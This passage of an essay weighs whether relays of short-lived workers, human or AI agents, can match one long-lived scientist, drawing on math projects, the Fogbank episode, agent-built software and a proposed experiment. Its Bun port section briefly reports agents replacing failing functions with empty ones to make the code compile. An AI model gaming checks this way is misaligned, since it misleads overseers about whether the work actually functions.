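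Bolan and colleagues attribute much of the success to how independent the tasks were. A contributor could use one technique on a few implications without understanding what the others were doing, and needed only a general familiarity with algebra. Openness also helped, because one person who joined later brought a useful theory that the first participants hadn't known.

The last few questions were much harder. Perhaps two dozen false implications each needed a delicate construction. The hardest took several months to refute and formalise, and the final proof has just over 4,000 lines of Lean from several contributors. They coordinated with a blueprint, a detailed plan of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, which they revised several times. This is good evidence that people can pass on parts of a difficult proof. But these contributors could stay as long as they liked, so it isn't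 evidence that a succession of people working a week each would have finished. The group could not settle a related question about operations on finite collections.

The organisers had also chosen a goal that suited a large group of volunteers. From the first day, they could list every question and say what would count as an answer, whereas a team working on brain uploading could do neither.

Even with these advantages, the project needed people who understood it as a whole. Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. If someone defines an operation incorrectly, Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong operation. A small group of maintainers therefore reviewed the definitions, created tasks and helped contributors who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues compare these maintainers to the lead scientist and senior researchers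 in a large experiment.

They also regret starting with too few maintainers. The project developed its own theory of free magmas, a basic structure in the subject, before anyone noticed that Lean's mathematical library already had one. By then, switching to the library's version didn't seem worth the effort. Automatic checking could not have caught the duplication, because all the proofs were correct. The programmers who extended Naur's compiler had made the same kind of mistake.

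### A proof too long for newcomers

About a hundred mathematicians worked on classifying the finite simple groups, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, without a proof checker. A group is a set of symmetries that can be combined and reversed. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles.

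Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for proving the classification of finite simple groups and coordinated much of the work. In the early 1980s he announced that the proof was complete, but the argument for one large family, the quasithin groups, existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof for this family in 2004 that ran to more than 1,000 pages.

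At five pages an hour, reading 10,000 pages takes 2,000 hours, or a full working year. A mathematician with one week could read 200 pages. She could still build on the rest, because mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't read. This lets many people divide the work, but it also means a gap in a proof can remain for years while others rely on the result.

As the experts on the classification of finite simple groups grew older, mathematicians worried that soon nobody would understand the proof well enough to repair it. Daniel Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began writing a shorter, more unified version, which Lyons, Solomon and others continued after Gorenstein died in 1992. They could rewrite the proof only because they had already mastered it, and some of them have worked on the new version for decades. Mathematicians working a week each would have to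 divide up the rewriting too, and somebody would have to notice when two parts of the argument could be combined.

### The material called Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, an American nuclear warhead carried by submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the warheads, which required more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes what went wrong.

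The agency had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA recognised the risk and planned to practise in the pilot plant, look into a substitute, and open a new factory early enough to relearn the process.

NNSA didn't follow this plan. The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when the agency moved the money elsewhere, and resumed only in part. The agency also dropped the substitute at first, because the Navy preferred Fogbank and the agency was confident it could make the material again. In March 2007 it discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. The trouble cost $69 million, of which $22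 million went on fixing production, $23 million on a substitute, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, read the auditors' report as evidence that poor planning did at least as much harm as the loss of trained staff. That is a fair explanation of the delay, since NNSA had known for years that it would have to relearn the process. But it had to relearn it only because so little knowledge had survived.

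Better records might not have been enough. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* highlights an article in a Los Alamos journal that traced the problem to a missing impurity. The product depended on this impurity, which had been in the original raw material, but modern purification removed it. The original workers apparently hadn't known it mattered, so they would have had no reason to record it. Collins had found the same with the transformer in one of his lasers.

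The new staff eventually recovered the process. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that, according to NNSA, production had been successful since spring 2008, about a year after the bad batches. This supports Christiano's claim about results, because people who had never made Fogbank worked out how to make it. They had a factory, a way to test what they made, and much longer than a week. Nukewatch concludes that the agency only needed to give the work some priority. But Nukewatch wanted to rebut people who had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for a new warhead, so both sides had a motive to present the case selectively.

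Complete records can get lost too. The Rocky Flats plant made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989 and documented everything, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. After the plant closed, its records went into boxes in a vault, and people nearly forgot about them. Newcomers to a large archive also depend on someone who knows what it contains.

A weekly relay would have one advantage over the people who first made Fogbank, who stayed for years and may have seen little reason to write instructions for a stranger. Week-long workers would have to write them every Friday, and their successors would find out on Monday whether the instructions worked. If a step was missing, the successors would still have the equipment and raw materials, whereas NNSA discovered what was missing about two decades later, after it had lost most of both.

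### The people who stay

Strangers could contribute much more easily when a project had a precise goal and a reliable way to check their work, as the Equational Theories Project did. When either was missing, people with long experience had to make up for it. Polymath's participants had to read one another's arguments to find mistakes, and the classification of finite simple groups depended on experts who knew which parts of the proof were unfinished.

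All of these projects had a few people who stayed and knew the overall plan. Polymath had Gowers and its other core members, the Equational Theories Project had its maintainers, and the classification had Gorenstein and then his successors. The attempt to make Fogbank again came closest to doing without them, since hardly anyone from the original production was left, but it still had permanent staff and a programme manager. GAO found that the manager lacked the authority to manage the factory's construction, which was one cause of the delay.

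This doesn't show that such people are indispensable. An organisation with a competent person in charge rarely has a reason to replace them every week, so there would be few examples even if weekly replacement worked.

Some of these people's work is also easy to hand over. In an earlier project, Tao had tracked by hand who was working on which task. The Equational Theories Project automated this, which left the organisers more time to review contributions. Reviewing a single proof also doesn't require months of experience with the project. The people who stayed needed notes too. At the busiest times the main organiser kept a daily log because, as Bolan and colleagues found, it can be hard to remember how a long project progressed.

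Choosing definitions and deciding how to organise the work are harder to hand over, because a bad choice may cause no trouble until months later. The maintainers put their first list of laws in one Lean file and only later found that this made the files too large. Somebody who stayed for a week would have left before seeing the results of her own choices, and could learn about such mistakes only by reading about her predecessors'.

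## AI agents that start each session without memory

A language-model agent is a program that lets an AI model work in steps. The model reads some text, chooses an action such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result and chooses again. It can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and it has no memory of a session after it ends. In the next session, the model has the same trained knowledge but can learn about earlier sessions only from the files they left behind. A series of sessions therefore closely resembles Christiano's relay.

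Handoffs can also happen within one long session. When the context window fills up, the agent's software can replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction, and the model continues from the summary. An agent that works for days may go through this many times.

Agents differ from scientists in ways that mostly help the relay. They read far faster than people. Copies of one model have the same skills, so weaker members don't hold up the team as they did in Ought's programming relay. An engineer can also run dozens or thousands of copies at once. But copies may also share blind spots, which would make them less useful for checking each other's work.

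### A compiler from nearly 2,000 sessions

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a large project that agents carried out in this way. Carlini, who works at the AI company Anthropic, reported in February 2026 that 16 copies of its model Claude had written a compiler for the programming language C. Whenever an agent finished a task, a simple loop started a new session in an empty working environment, with the same instructions and the current code. The agent in the new session picked a task, claimed it by writing a small text file, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and deleted the file. The agents had no other way to communicate, and no agent was in charge. They had instructions to keep the project's descriptions and progress files up to date, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

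After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the compiler had 100,000 lines. It could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard collections. The sessions cost just under $20,000. The average session accounted for about 50 lines of the final program and, if all 16 agents ran day and night, lasted about 2 hours 40 minutes.

Across all sessions, the agents read two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 140 million. They read about a million tokens per session, or roughly 750,000 words, though this probably includes much of the text several times, because an agent rereads its context at each step. Even if nine-tenths was repetition, a person would need five hours to read the rest. Agents can therefore catch up quickly where people could not. But Carlini found that an agent starting a new session still spent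 significant time getting oriented, especially in a large project.

He told the agents what to build and specified some of the design, but he put most of his effort into the tests. He thought these had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks that stopped them from submitting such changes.

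The tests also made the work easy to divide, since each agent could take a different failing test. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it is one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the problem was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the agent could narrow it down further. This let the agents work on different bugs in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took an additional technique.

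Carlini found this way of dividing the task himself, and it required a finished compiler, GCC, to compare with. A team trying to do something for the first time has no finished version to compare its work with.

By the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining faults but only partly succeeded. For example, Linux limits one part of the start-up code on x86 processors to 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it uses GCC for that part. Like the programmers who extended Naur's compiler, the agents also tended to write code for things the program could already do, and Carlini gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates.

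The catch-up model predicts that a project will stall as it grows, but Carlini's explanation is that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the AI model's abilities. His results can't distinguish between these explanations, because he didn't compare them with longer sessions of the same model. He had, however, tried the same project with earlier models. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a working compiler that couldn't build any large program, while its successor, Opus 4.6, produced one that could build Linux. How far a relay gets thus depends heavily on each worker's ability, which Christiano's question holds fixed.

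Chris Lattner, known for his work on the compilers LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. He was generally impressed, according to the software blogger Willison (2026). Lattner thought that designing and maintaining programs become more important as AI takes over writing code.

### Translating a program that already worked

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun, ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at the busiest times. The resulting Rust version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms. At Anthropic's usual prices, the work would have cost around $165,000. Sumner is not a neutral source,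 because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, or 150 working weeks in total. If 64 agents had worked around the clock for all 11 days, they would have put in about 420 weeks of 40 hours, just under three times as much. The true ratio is lower because 64 was the peak number of agents. But an agent's hour isn't comparable to an engineer's, and the engineers' time is only an estimate.

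Most of the state was already written down in the old program, which showed what each piece of the new one should do. The rules for memory were an exception. In Zig, programmers write out when the program should release each piece of memory, and the reasons for that timing may lie in several distant files. Rust needs explicit rules. Before translating anything, Sumner had agents trace every field of every data structure through the program and propose a rule for it, which two other agents then criticised. The results went into a table, which turned a piece of wide state into something all later agents could look up one line at a time.

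Sumner also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and every agent received the resulting guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasons, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. They then worked on Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks. Within two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

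For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for signs of trouble. When something went wrong, he had the workflow changed instead of correcting the code by hand. At first, agents ran commands that undid one another's work. Later, when he asked them to get every part to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, so he added a rule for the reviewers against such workarounds. An agent that joined for a few hours could have made the same correction only if it had noticed that the instructions were producing the wrong kind of result across the whole program.

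The port introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. One began when an agent set the size of certain blocks to 64, where the old program had used 2,048, and left a comment that a later phase should supply the proper value. The comment was accurate and in the right place, but no agent had the task of acting on it, and the value stayed at 64. The tests passed anyway, and real projects then ran into a limit on the number of file names.

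In July, Willison (2026) found a version of Bun that its developers had not yet released inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This supports Sumner's statement that the tool already runs on the port. The port is therefore good enough for everyday use, and few relays of short-lived workers have achieved that on this scale. However, a translation is about as easy to hand from one worker to the next as a large project can be.

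### A million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each agent a single move to make in the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player has to move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

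Each agent received a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Each of the 20 discs can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) positions, and 32 bits are enough to specify one. The changing part of the message was therefore well below Christiano's threshold of 100 bits.

A model that makes a mistake once in a thousand moves would have practically no chance of getting through a million. The researchers therefore asked several agents for each move and continued until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and wrong answers are independent and always the same, the chance of completing s moves without a mistake is

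(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35 per cent chance of completing the puzzle, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. The researchers' system used a small, cheap model, required a lead of three, and made every move correctly.

To reduce the mistakes that agents shared, the researchers discarded very long or badly formatted answers, which were more likely to be wrong. This lowered the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

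Meyerson and colleagues argue that models become less reliable as their context fills up, so in this puzzle an agent that sees only the current position does better than one that remembers every move. According to an earlier study they cite, leading models working alone mostly solved the puzzle with up to five or six discs and failed with more. Scientists may also do better without a full record of earlier work, but they are unlikely to know in advance which parts they can leave out.

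The agents had that knowledge because their instructions included the strategy. They fit Zhu's description of human transistors, and people can trust the result only because they already understood the method. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution and not insight. They have also begun letting agents split up tasks themselves and vote on the proposed splits, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split into such small steps, or whose split would take too much computing to find.

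### When a team does worse than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In some teams the members worked separately, in others they discussed their results or reported to a coordinator. A team had the same total budget as a single agent. The table gives the change in the average success rate when a team replaced the single agent:

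| Task | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| System administration and similar tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis suited teams because several agents could examine different sources at once. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent took three steps. It looked up the recipe, put the stones in place and made the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes no time, and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did useful work, and the team used up its budget on messages.

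Kim and colleagues explain the losses partly by the agents' need to compress into messages what a single agent would remember, which is the problem of wide state. Their result is weak evidence against Christiano, though, because he allows the team 2,000 times as much labour as the individual. A team with even twice the individual's budget could have let one member do the whole planning task and ignored the others. The comparison is more useful to someone deciding how to spend a fixed amount of money.

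*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight. In larger teams, total token use kept rising and coordination accounted for a larger share of it. This resembles the pattern Brooks described, but the figures measure token use, not the quality of the work.

### Research without a test suite

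Carlini and Sumner could tell at any time how many tests their programs passed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues chose a task without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computers for its experiments. One or more of each original paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the result as they would a submission to a leading conference.

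The agents did all of the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when a test failed. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by claiming less and adding caveats.

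The AI reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human reviewers considered most serious, but they also listed many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A newcomer reading complete notes can also struggle to tell which points matter most, as one player found in Ought's relay.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure, and only one is clearly a failure of memory. As the days went by, the agents stopped following rules they had acknowledged at the start, such as the paper's length limit, and the researchers attributed this to compaction. The other failures were poor judgment of what makes a good paper, uncreative responses to criticism, unwillingness to abandon a failing approach, and poor use of time and money. These failures show that workers who can do the engineering can't necessarily do the science, however many of them there are. They don't show that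 Christiano's relay would fail, because a competent scientist would bring better judgment to her week.

Less memory might even have helped the agents in one respect, because they rarely restarted the project from scratch. They could have given it to a copy of themselves with no memory of the failed approaches, and they often started such copies for other purposes.

The evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The lead researchers also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. To check whether the model or the software around it caused the failures, they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It spent its $3,000 in a little over two days and failed in much the same ways. They intend to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

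### Lemmas that mathematicians had already chosen

In a project called First Proof, mathematicians did the open-ended part of the work before the AI systems started. The organisers collected lemmas, which are results proved on the way to a larger theorem, from mathematicians who had found proofs but not yet published them. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the first ten lemmas in February 2026, though it was sometimes unclear how much help they had received from people.

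For the second ten problems, the organisers ran four systems themselves and gave each up to 24 hours per problem. The known proofs were up to eight pages long. Thirty mathematicians graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Some proofs were correct and quite different from the known ones, some copied published work without citing it, and others were wrong. The most successful system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, combined several models that could exchange messages and keep working on a hard problem. It cost $3,186. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved several problems for $117, while a system from UCLA cost nearly $4,800 and did not come first. Additional labour therefore seems to help only if the system uses it well.

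A lemma of this kind is like an assignment at the bottom of Christiano's tree. The results suggest that short-lived workers can now do many such assignments, including difficult ones, but it is less clear that they can do the work of the layers above. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, said that AI had so far shown an aptitude for solving questions, but not for asking them or for developing the frameworks needed to answer them. A colleague of his had used AI to produce 100 questions over a few months, and one was really good. That rate would be plenty for Christiano's search through many suggestions, but here a mathematician had to pick out the good question.

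Combining the answers would also take effort. Some correct proofs were so awkward that a mathematician needed hours to follow them. The referees noticed that the answers often gave many citations for routine steps and less detail for the hardest steps, where a successor would need it. The organiser Mohammed Abouzaid said that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions are to check.

### Learning from notes alone

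People who work on a project for a year also become better at it. Researchers disagree about whether notes can replace continual learning, which is a system's ability to keep learning from its work. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared using language models to teaching the saxophone to a series of pupils who each get one attempt. When a pupil makes a mistake, the teacher sends the pupil away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never held a saxophone. Patel thinks no pupil would ever learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also doubts that text in a context window can replace learning that changes the model itself.

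People usually reply that a model with a long context and good notes doesn't need to change. The compiler project partly supports this, since nearly 2,000 sessions in a row made progress with only files to guide them. But Claude already knew a great deal about compilers and mostly had to learn the details of this one. It could also see immediately from the tests whether each session had succeeded.

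A test by researchers at Epoch AI, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, is closer to Patel's example. Several leading models played a complex board game and could record what they learned in a notebook for later games. After 30 games they had not improved. The models might have written bad notes, or they might have been unable to use good ones, and Patel's argument requires the second. Giving the models notes written by a skilled player could distinguish between these explanations.

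The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also included unplanned memory resets. A software fault repeatedly ended the agent's session, and the researchers arranged for a new one to start with the project's files and a short summary of the error. The resets happened 14 times in one project and five times in the other. The researchers saw no difference in the quality of the two papers or in the kinds of mistakes, and concluded that the resets had little effect. This slightly supports Christiano's view, but the two agents were working on different questions, and both papers were so poor that losing some memory could hardly have made them worse.

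Engineers can get around the limits of notes by training the next model on the record of earlier sessions. Iterated amplification relies on this step, so Patel's objection applies less to that plan than to a relay in which every worker starts with the same training. But if no session ever does the task well, the record contains no good work to imitate.

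## How to test the claim

Ought never timed people who solved its puzzles alone, and Carlini had no long session to compare with his nearly 2,000 short ones, so neither could say how much a project loses when its workers keep changing. When Christiano proposed an experiment in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he first wanted to know what Yudkowsky expected to work and to fail. Both sides would need to write down such predictions before the experiment starts, because they could explain away almost any result on a hard problem.

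### The labour-ratio curve

The labour ratio depends on how long each worker stays and how long the project is, so the experiment has to measure a curve, not a single number. If reading is the only cost of a handover, the catch-up model gives the shape of this curve for a relay. Let x be the length of the project divided by the relay's ceiling. When newcomers absorb old work much faster than their predecessors did it, the labour ratio is approximately

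−ln(1 − x)/x

The table shows the ratio if newcomers need 0.01 hours to absorb each hour of earlier work.

| Lifetime | 500-hour project | 2,000-hour project | 3,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | No team is large enough | No team is large enough | No team is large enough |
| One day | 1.6 | No team is large enough | No team is large enough |
| One week | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Four weeks | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

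The ratio stays low until the project is almost as long as the ceiling, then rises steeply. It is 2.6 at nine-tenths of the ceiling and 6.9 at 99.9 per cent. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours, scientists working a week each would need more than eight times one scientist's labour only if the project were within an hour and a half of that ceiling.

This means the experiment can be much smaller than Christiano's question suggests. Nobody can observe an infinite ratio, but the organisers can grade a team's work after the team has used one, two, four and eight times the continuous worker's labour. If the last doubling hardly improves the work and it is still worse than the continuous worker's, hiring 100,000 scientists probably won't help. Projects that depend on a rare idea are an exception. Their ratio may be in the thousands, so the organisers should test the search for ideas separately, with many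 short attempts.

The participants in the 2018 thread would expect different curves. Christiano has to predict a finite ratio, perhaps as high as 2,000, for week-long workers on a year-long project. The commenter who worried about wide state would predict that, on a long enough project, the team's work levels off below the continuous worker's no matter how many people join. Zhu would predict that week-long workers succeed and ten-minute workers fail, unless the ten-minute workers become human transistors. A team of human transistors could also have a finite ratio, so the curve alone can't test his view.

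### Three arms

In the first arm, one person works on the project from beginning to end. In the second, each member of a team works on the project for a short time, then hands it to the next person. In the third, the same number of people each work for the same short time, but each starts from nothing and sees nobody else's work.

Without the third arm, the organisers could mistake luck for accumulated progress. Suppose that anyone who works on a problem for a short time has a 5 per cent chance of solving all of it. At least one of 52 people working separately will then succeed 93 per cent of the time. If a relay of 52 people also succeeds 93 per cent of the time, the notes they passed on haven't helped. Christiano could still count this as a success, since his claim is about results, but the result wouldn't carry over to longer projects. If a project has five stages and a newcomer has a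 5 per cent chance of completing each, only one solo attempt in 3.2 million gets through all five. Even 100,000 people working separately would have only a 3 per cent chance that one of them finishes. A relay whose members recognise each success and pass it on needs about 100 people on average.

Psychologists who study groups use a similar control. They compare an interacting group with a "nominal group", the same number of people working independently, as Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues describe in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*. The result can depend on which member of the nominal group they use for the comparison. *The Task Space* reports an experiment with 1,231 people and 20 tasks, in which groups beat a randomly chosen member in 93 per cent of conditions but the best member in only 26 per cent. The AI teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) likewise matched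 or beat their average member but not their best.

A relay should therefore have to beat the best of the separate attempts. But a real team would also have to find out which attempt was best, so the organisers should ask another short-term worker to choose one without knowing the answer, and report how the relay compares with both the best attempt and the chosen one.

### Tasks that differ on purpose

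Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues argue that a century of experiments on groups has not produced a coherent body of knowledge, because each experiment tested its own hypothesis under its own conditions and nobody recorded those conditions in a way that allowed comparison. The relays in this debate have the same problem. Ought's programmers and Derex's wheel-builders differed in their tasks, feedback, notes and number of attempts, so we can't tell which difference explains why the wheels improved and most of the programs failed.

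Even a careful experiment can mislead if it tests only one task. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) found that groups were more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks but not on simple ones. *The Task Space* confirms that groups gain more from complexity when they assign students to rooms, but finds the opposite in the game Whac-a-Mole. Across all of that study's conditions, groups ranged from three times worse to 60 per cent better than the best individual. The best predictor of these results was whether people could show that an answer was correct. Sorting tasks into a traditional set of types predicted the results no better than ignoring the task.

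Those groups worked together on short laboratory tasks, so their scores are weak evidence about relays. A test of Christiano's claim needs tasks with and without automatic checking, and it needs both tasks with wide state and tasks that are easy to summarise. Otherwise, either side could blame an unwelcome result on the choice of task.

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues recommend listing every condition that might matter and sampling widely from the combinations. For this experiment, the list might include checking, width of state, project length, lifetime, team structure, length of notes, who plans the work, and the workers' ability. With two settings for each, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The organisers could start with a random sample, fit a model to the results, and then run the combinations where the model's predictions are least certain. If two experiments with the same settings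 gave different results, the list would probably be missing a condition that matters.

They also argue that this approach saves money, because a typical paper in their field costs about $100,000 in researchers' labour and only $1,000 in data collection. That doesn't hold here, because collecting the data means paying for scientists' working time. Wide sampling is therefore realistic only with short projects or AI agents.

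For the full-length test, each task should be to reach a result that took a competent scientist about a year and isn't yet public. The original scientist's time is only a rough guide to the task's length, because that project succeeded and others may have spent a year on a similar problem and found nothing. The experiment therefore needs its own scientists to work alone on each task for a year, preferably several per task.

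### Keeping the comparison fair

Zhu assumed that all the scientists start with the same knowledge. Drawing everyone at random from one pool does not quite ensure this. A team of 52 has a 65 per cent chance of including somebody from the top 2 per cent of the pool, while a single continuous worker has a 2 per cent chance of being in that group. If that team member solves the problem in one turn, the relay's success is weak evidence about handovers. The organisers can reduce this advantage by recruiting people of similar ability, and use the third arm to measure how much of it remains.

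Experimenters should also vary what workers can pass on. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that is a useful model. It varies which past evidence an AI agent receives and keeps everything else the same, including the amount of evidence. Human successors could receive the unfinished product alone, the product with a page of notes, or the complete record. If successors do as well with the page as with the complete record, the project's state is easy to compress. If the record helps but takes most of a successor's allotted time to read, that supports the commenter's worry about wide state.

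Organisers can also measure directly how long newcomers take to catch up. *Handoff Debt* (2026) stopped AI agents at 181 points across 75 programming tasks, then had three models take over from each point with four different views of the earlier work, for 2,172 runs in all. Organisers could stop a year-long project after 100, 500 and 1,000 hours and time how long newcomers need before they can do the next piece correctly. These times would show whether reading time grows in proportion to the work already done, more slowly, or not at all. The organisers could then predict the labour ratio before running the full relay.

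The relay and the tree should have the same amount of labour available. In each, the short-lived workers must plan the work themselves, following general instructions that the organisers wrote before seeing the task. If the organisers study the problem for months and then hand out well-chosen pieces, they are doing the job of the long-lived scientist whom the team is supposed to replace. A separate condition could let one planner stay throughout and count her hours. If only the teams with a permanent planner succeed, Christiano's claim fails for that kind of task, though the result might still be useful to a laboratory director.

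### Grading the result and questioning the team

Experts should grade the final reports without knowing which arm produced them. Repeated explanations could reveal that a report came from a relay, so an editor can put every report into the same format without adding anything. A team matches the continuous workers if its report scores at least as well as their median report.

A team could produce a good report without understanding it, so the test also needs an oral examination. This would apply Christiano's criterion that the team should be able to answer any question a long-lived person could. The examiners should write the questions after the project ends, so that nobody can prepare notes for them. They might ask why the team gave up an early approach, what would follow if a certain measurement were wrong, or how to adapt the method to a new case.

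The team would take the examination twice. The first time, it can use as many short-lived workers as it likes to divide up the questions and consult the record. This is Christiano's test, which allows slow answers. The second time, one worker must study the record and answer alone within a single lifetime. If the team passes together but no single worker passes, the team has produced something that none of its members understands. Zhu would expect this with workers who last ten minutes, but not with workers who last a week.

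The examiners can also test his worry about safety by secretly changing the purpose of one part of the project. In the YouTube example, they might replace an accurate count of views with one that counts each view three times. A worker who understands the project should notice that the change defeats the project's aim. The examiners should give the continuous workers the same test, since they might miss the change too.

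### A working week split among 52 people

Few funders would pay for many year-long trials. A cheaper version could use a smaller project and keep the 52-to-1 ratio between working times. Each continuous worker would have 40 hours for the project, and each short-term worker would have about 46 minutes.

For each task, suppose three people work continuously, and each of three relays, with up to 416 workers, gets eight times one continuous worker's hours. Another 416 people work separately, and the organisers form the third arm by drawing groups of various sizes from them at random, as *The Task Space* did. The three arms take 120, 960 and 320 hours respectively, or 1,400 hours per task. Fourteen tasks would take 19,600 hours and cost $980,000 at $50 an hour. The same 1,664 short-term workers could take part in every task, for just under 11 hours each in total.

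With 14 tasks, the experiment has 42 continuous workers and 42 relays. If the runs were independent, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60 to 30 per cent. The real chance probably differs somewhat, because runs on the same task resemble one another.

In the catch-up model, x doesn't change if the project and the lifetime shrink in proportion. The small experiment can therefore test whether work survives 51 or more handovers, but not whether a week is long enough, because some of the time newcomers need to get started doesn't shrink. If every newcomer needs 20 minutes to understand the question, that takes up 43 per cent of a 46-minute lifetime but less than 1 per cent of a week. If newcomers also need 0.01 hours to absorb each hour of earlier work, the labour ratio is about 4.8 for the 46-minute workers and 1.4 for week-long workers on a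 52-week project. Experimenters who stopped at four times the continuous worker's labour would wrongly conclude that the small relay had failed.

Other differences make the small relay easier than the year-long one. A 40-hour project can't depend on a concept that takes a competent person three weeks to learn, and its complete notes may fit on a few pages. So even if 46-minute workers succeeded, that wouldn't show that week-long workers can do a year of science.

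Varying the project's length and the workers' lifetimes separately would help. With 46-minute workers, understanding the question takes the same share of each turn in a 20-hour project as in a 40-hour one, but reading earlier work takes a larger share as that work accumulates. The organisers can thus estimate the two times separately and predict the ratio for longer lifetimes. They could check the prediction by having 52 people work a day each on a project of just over ten weeks. Yudkowsky understood Christiano's plan to use lifetimes of a day, so this would also test that plan directly.

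Completing a full tree of week-long assignments would take too much labour, but Christiano's idea of filling in reasoning only where somebody challenges it would make it practical to complete part of one. People without a time limit first write short answers for every branch. A critic then chooses a branch, and workers limited to a week each have to work it out in full. In the uploading example, one path from top to bottom takes 11 working weeks, compared with 4,904 for the whole tree. If one path in twenty contains a serious mistake, 20 random challenges have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. However, the people without a time limit may already have done the hard part by deciding how to divide the problem.

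### One model with its memory cleared

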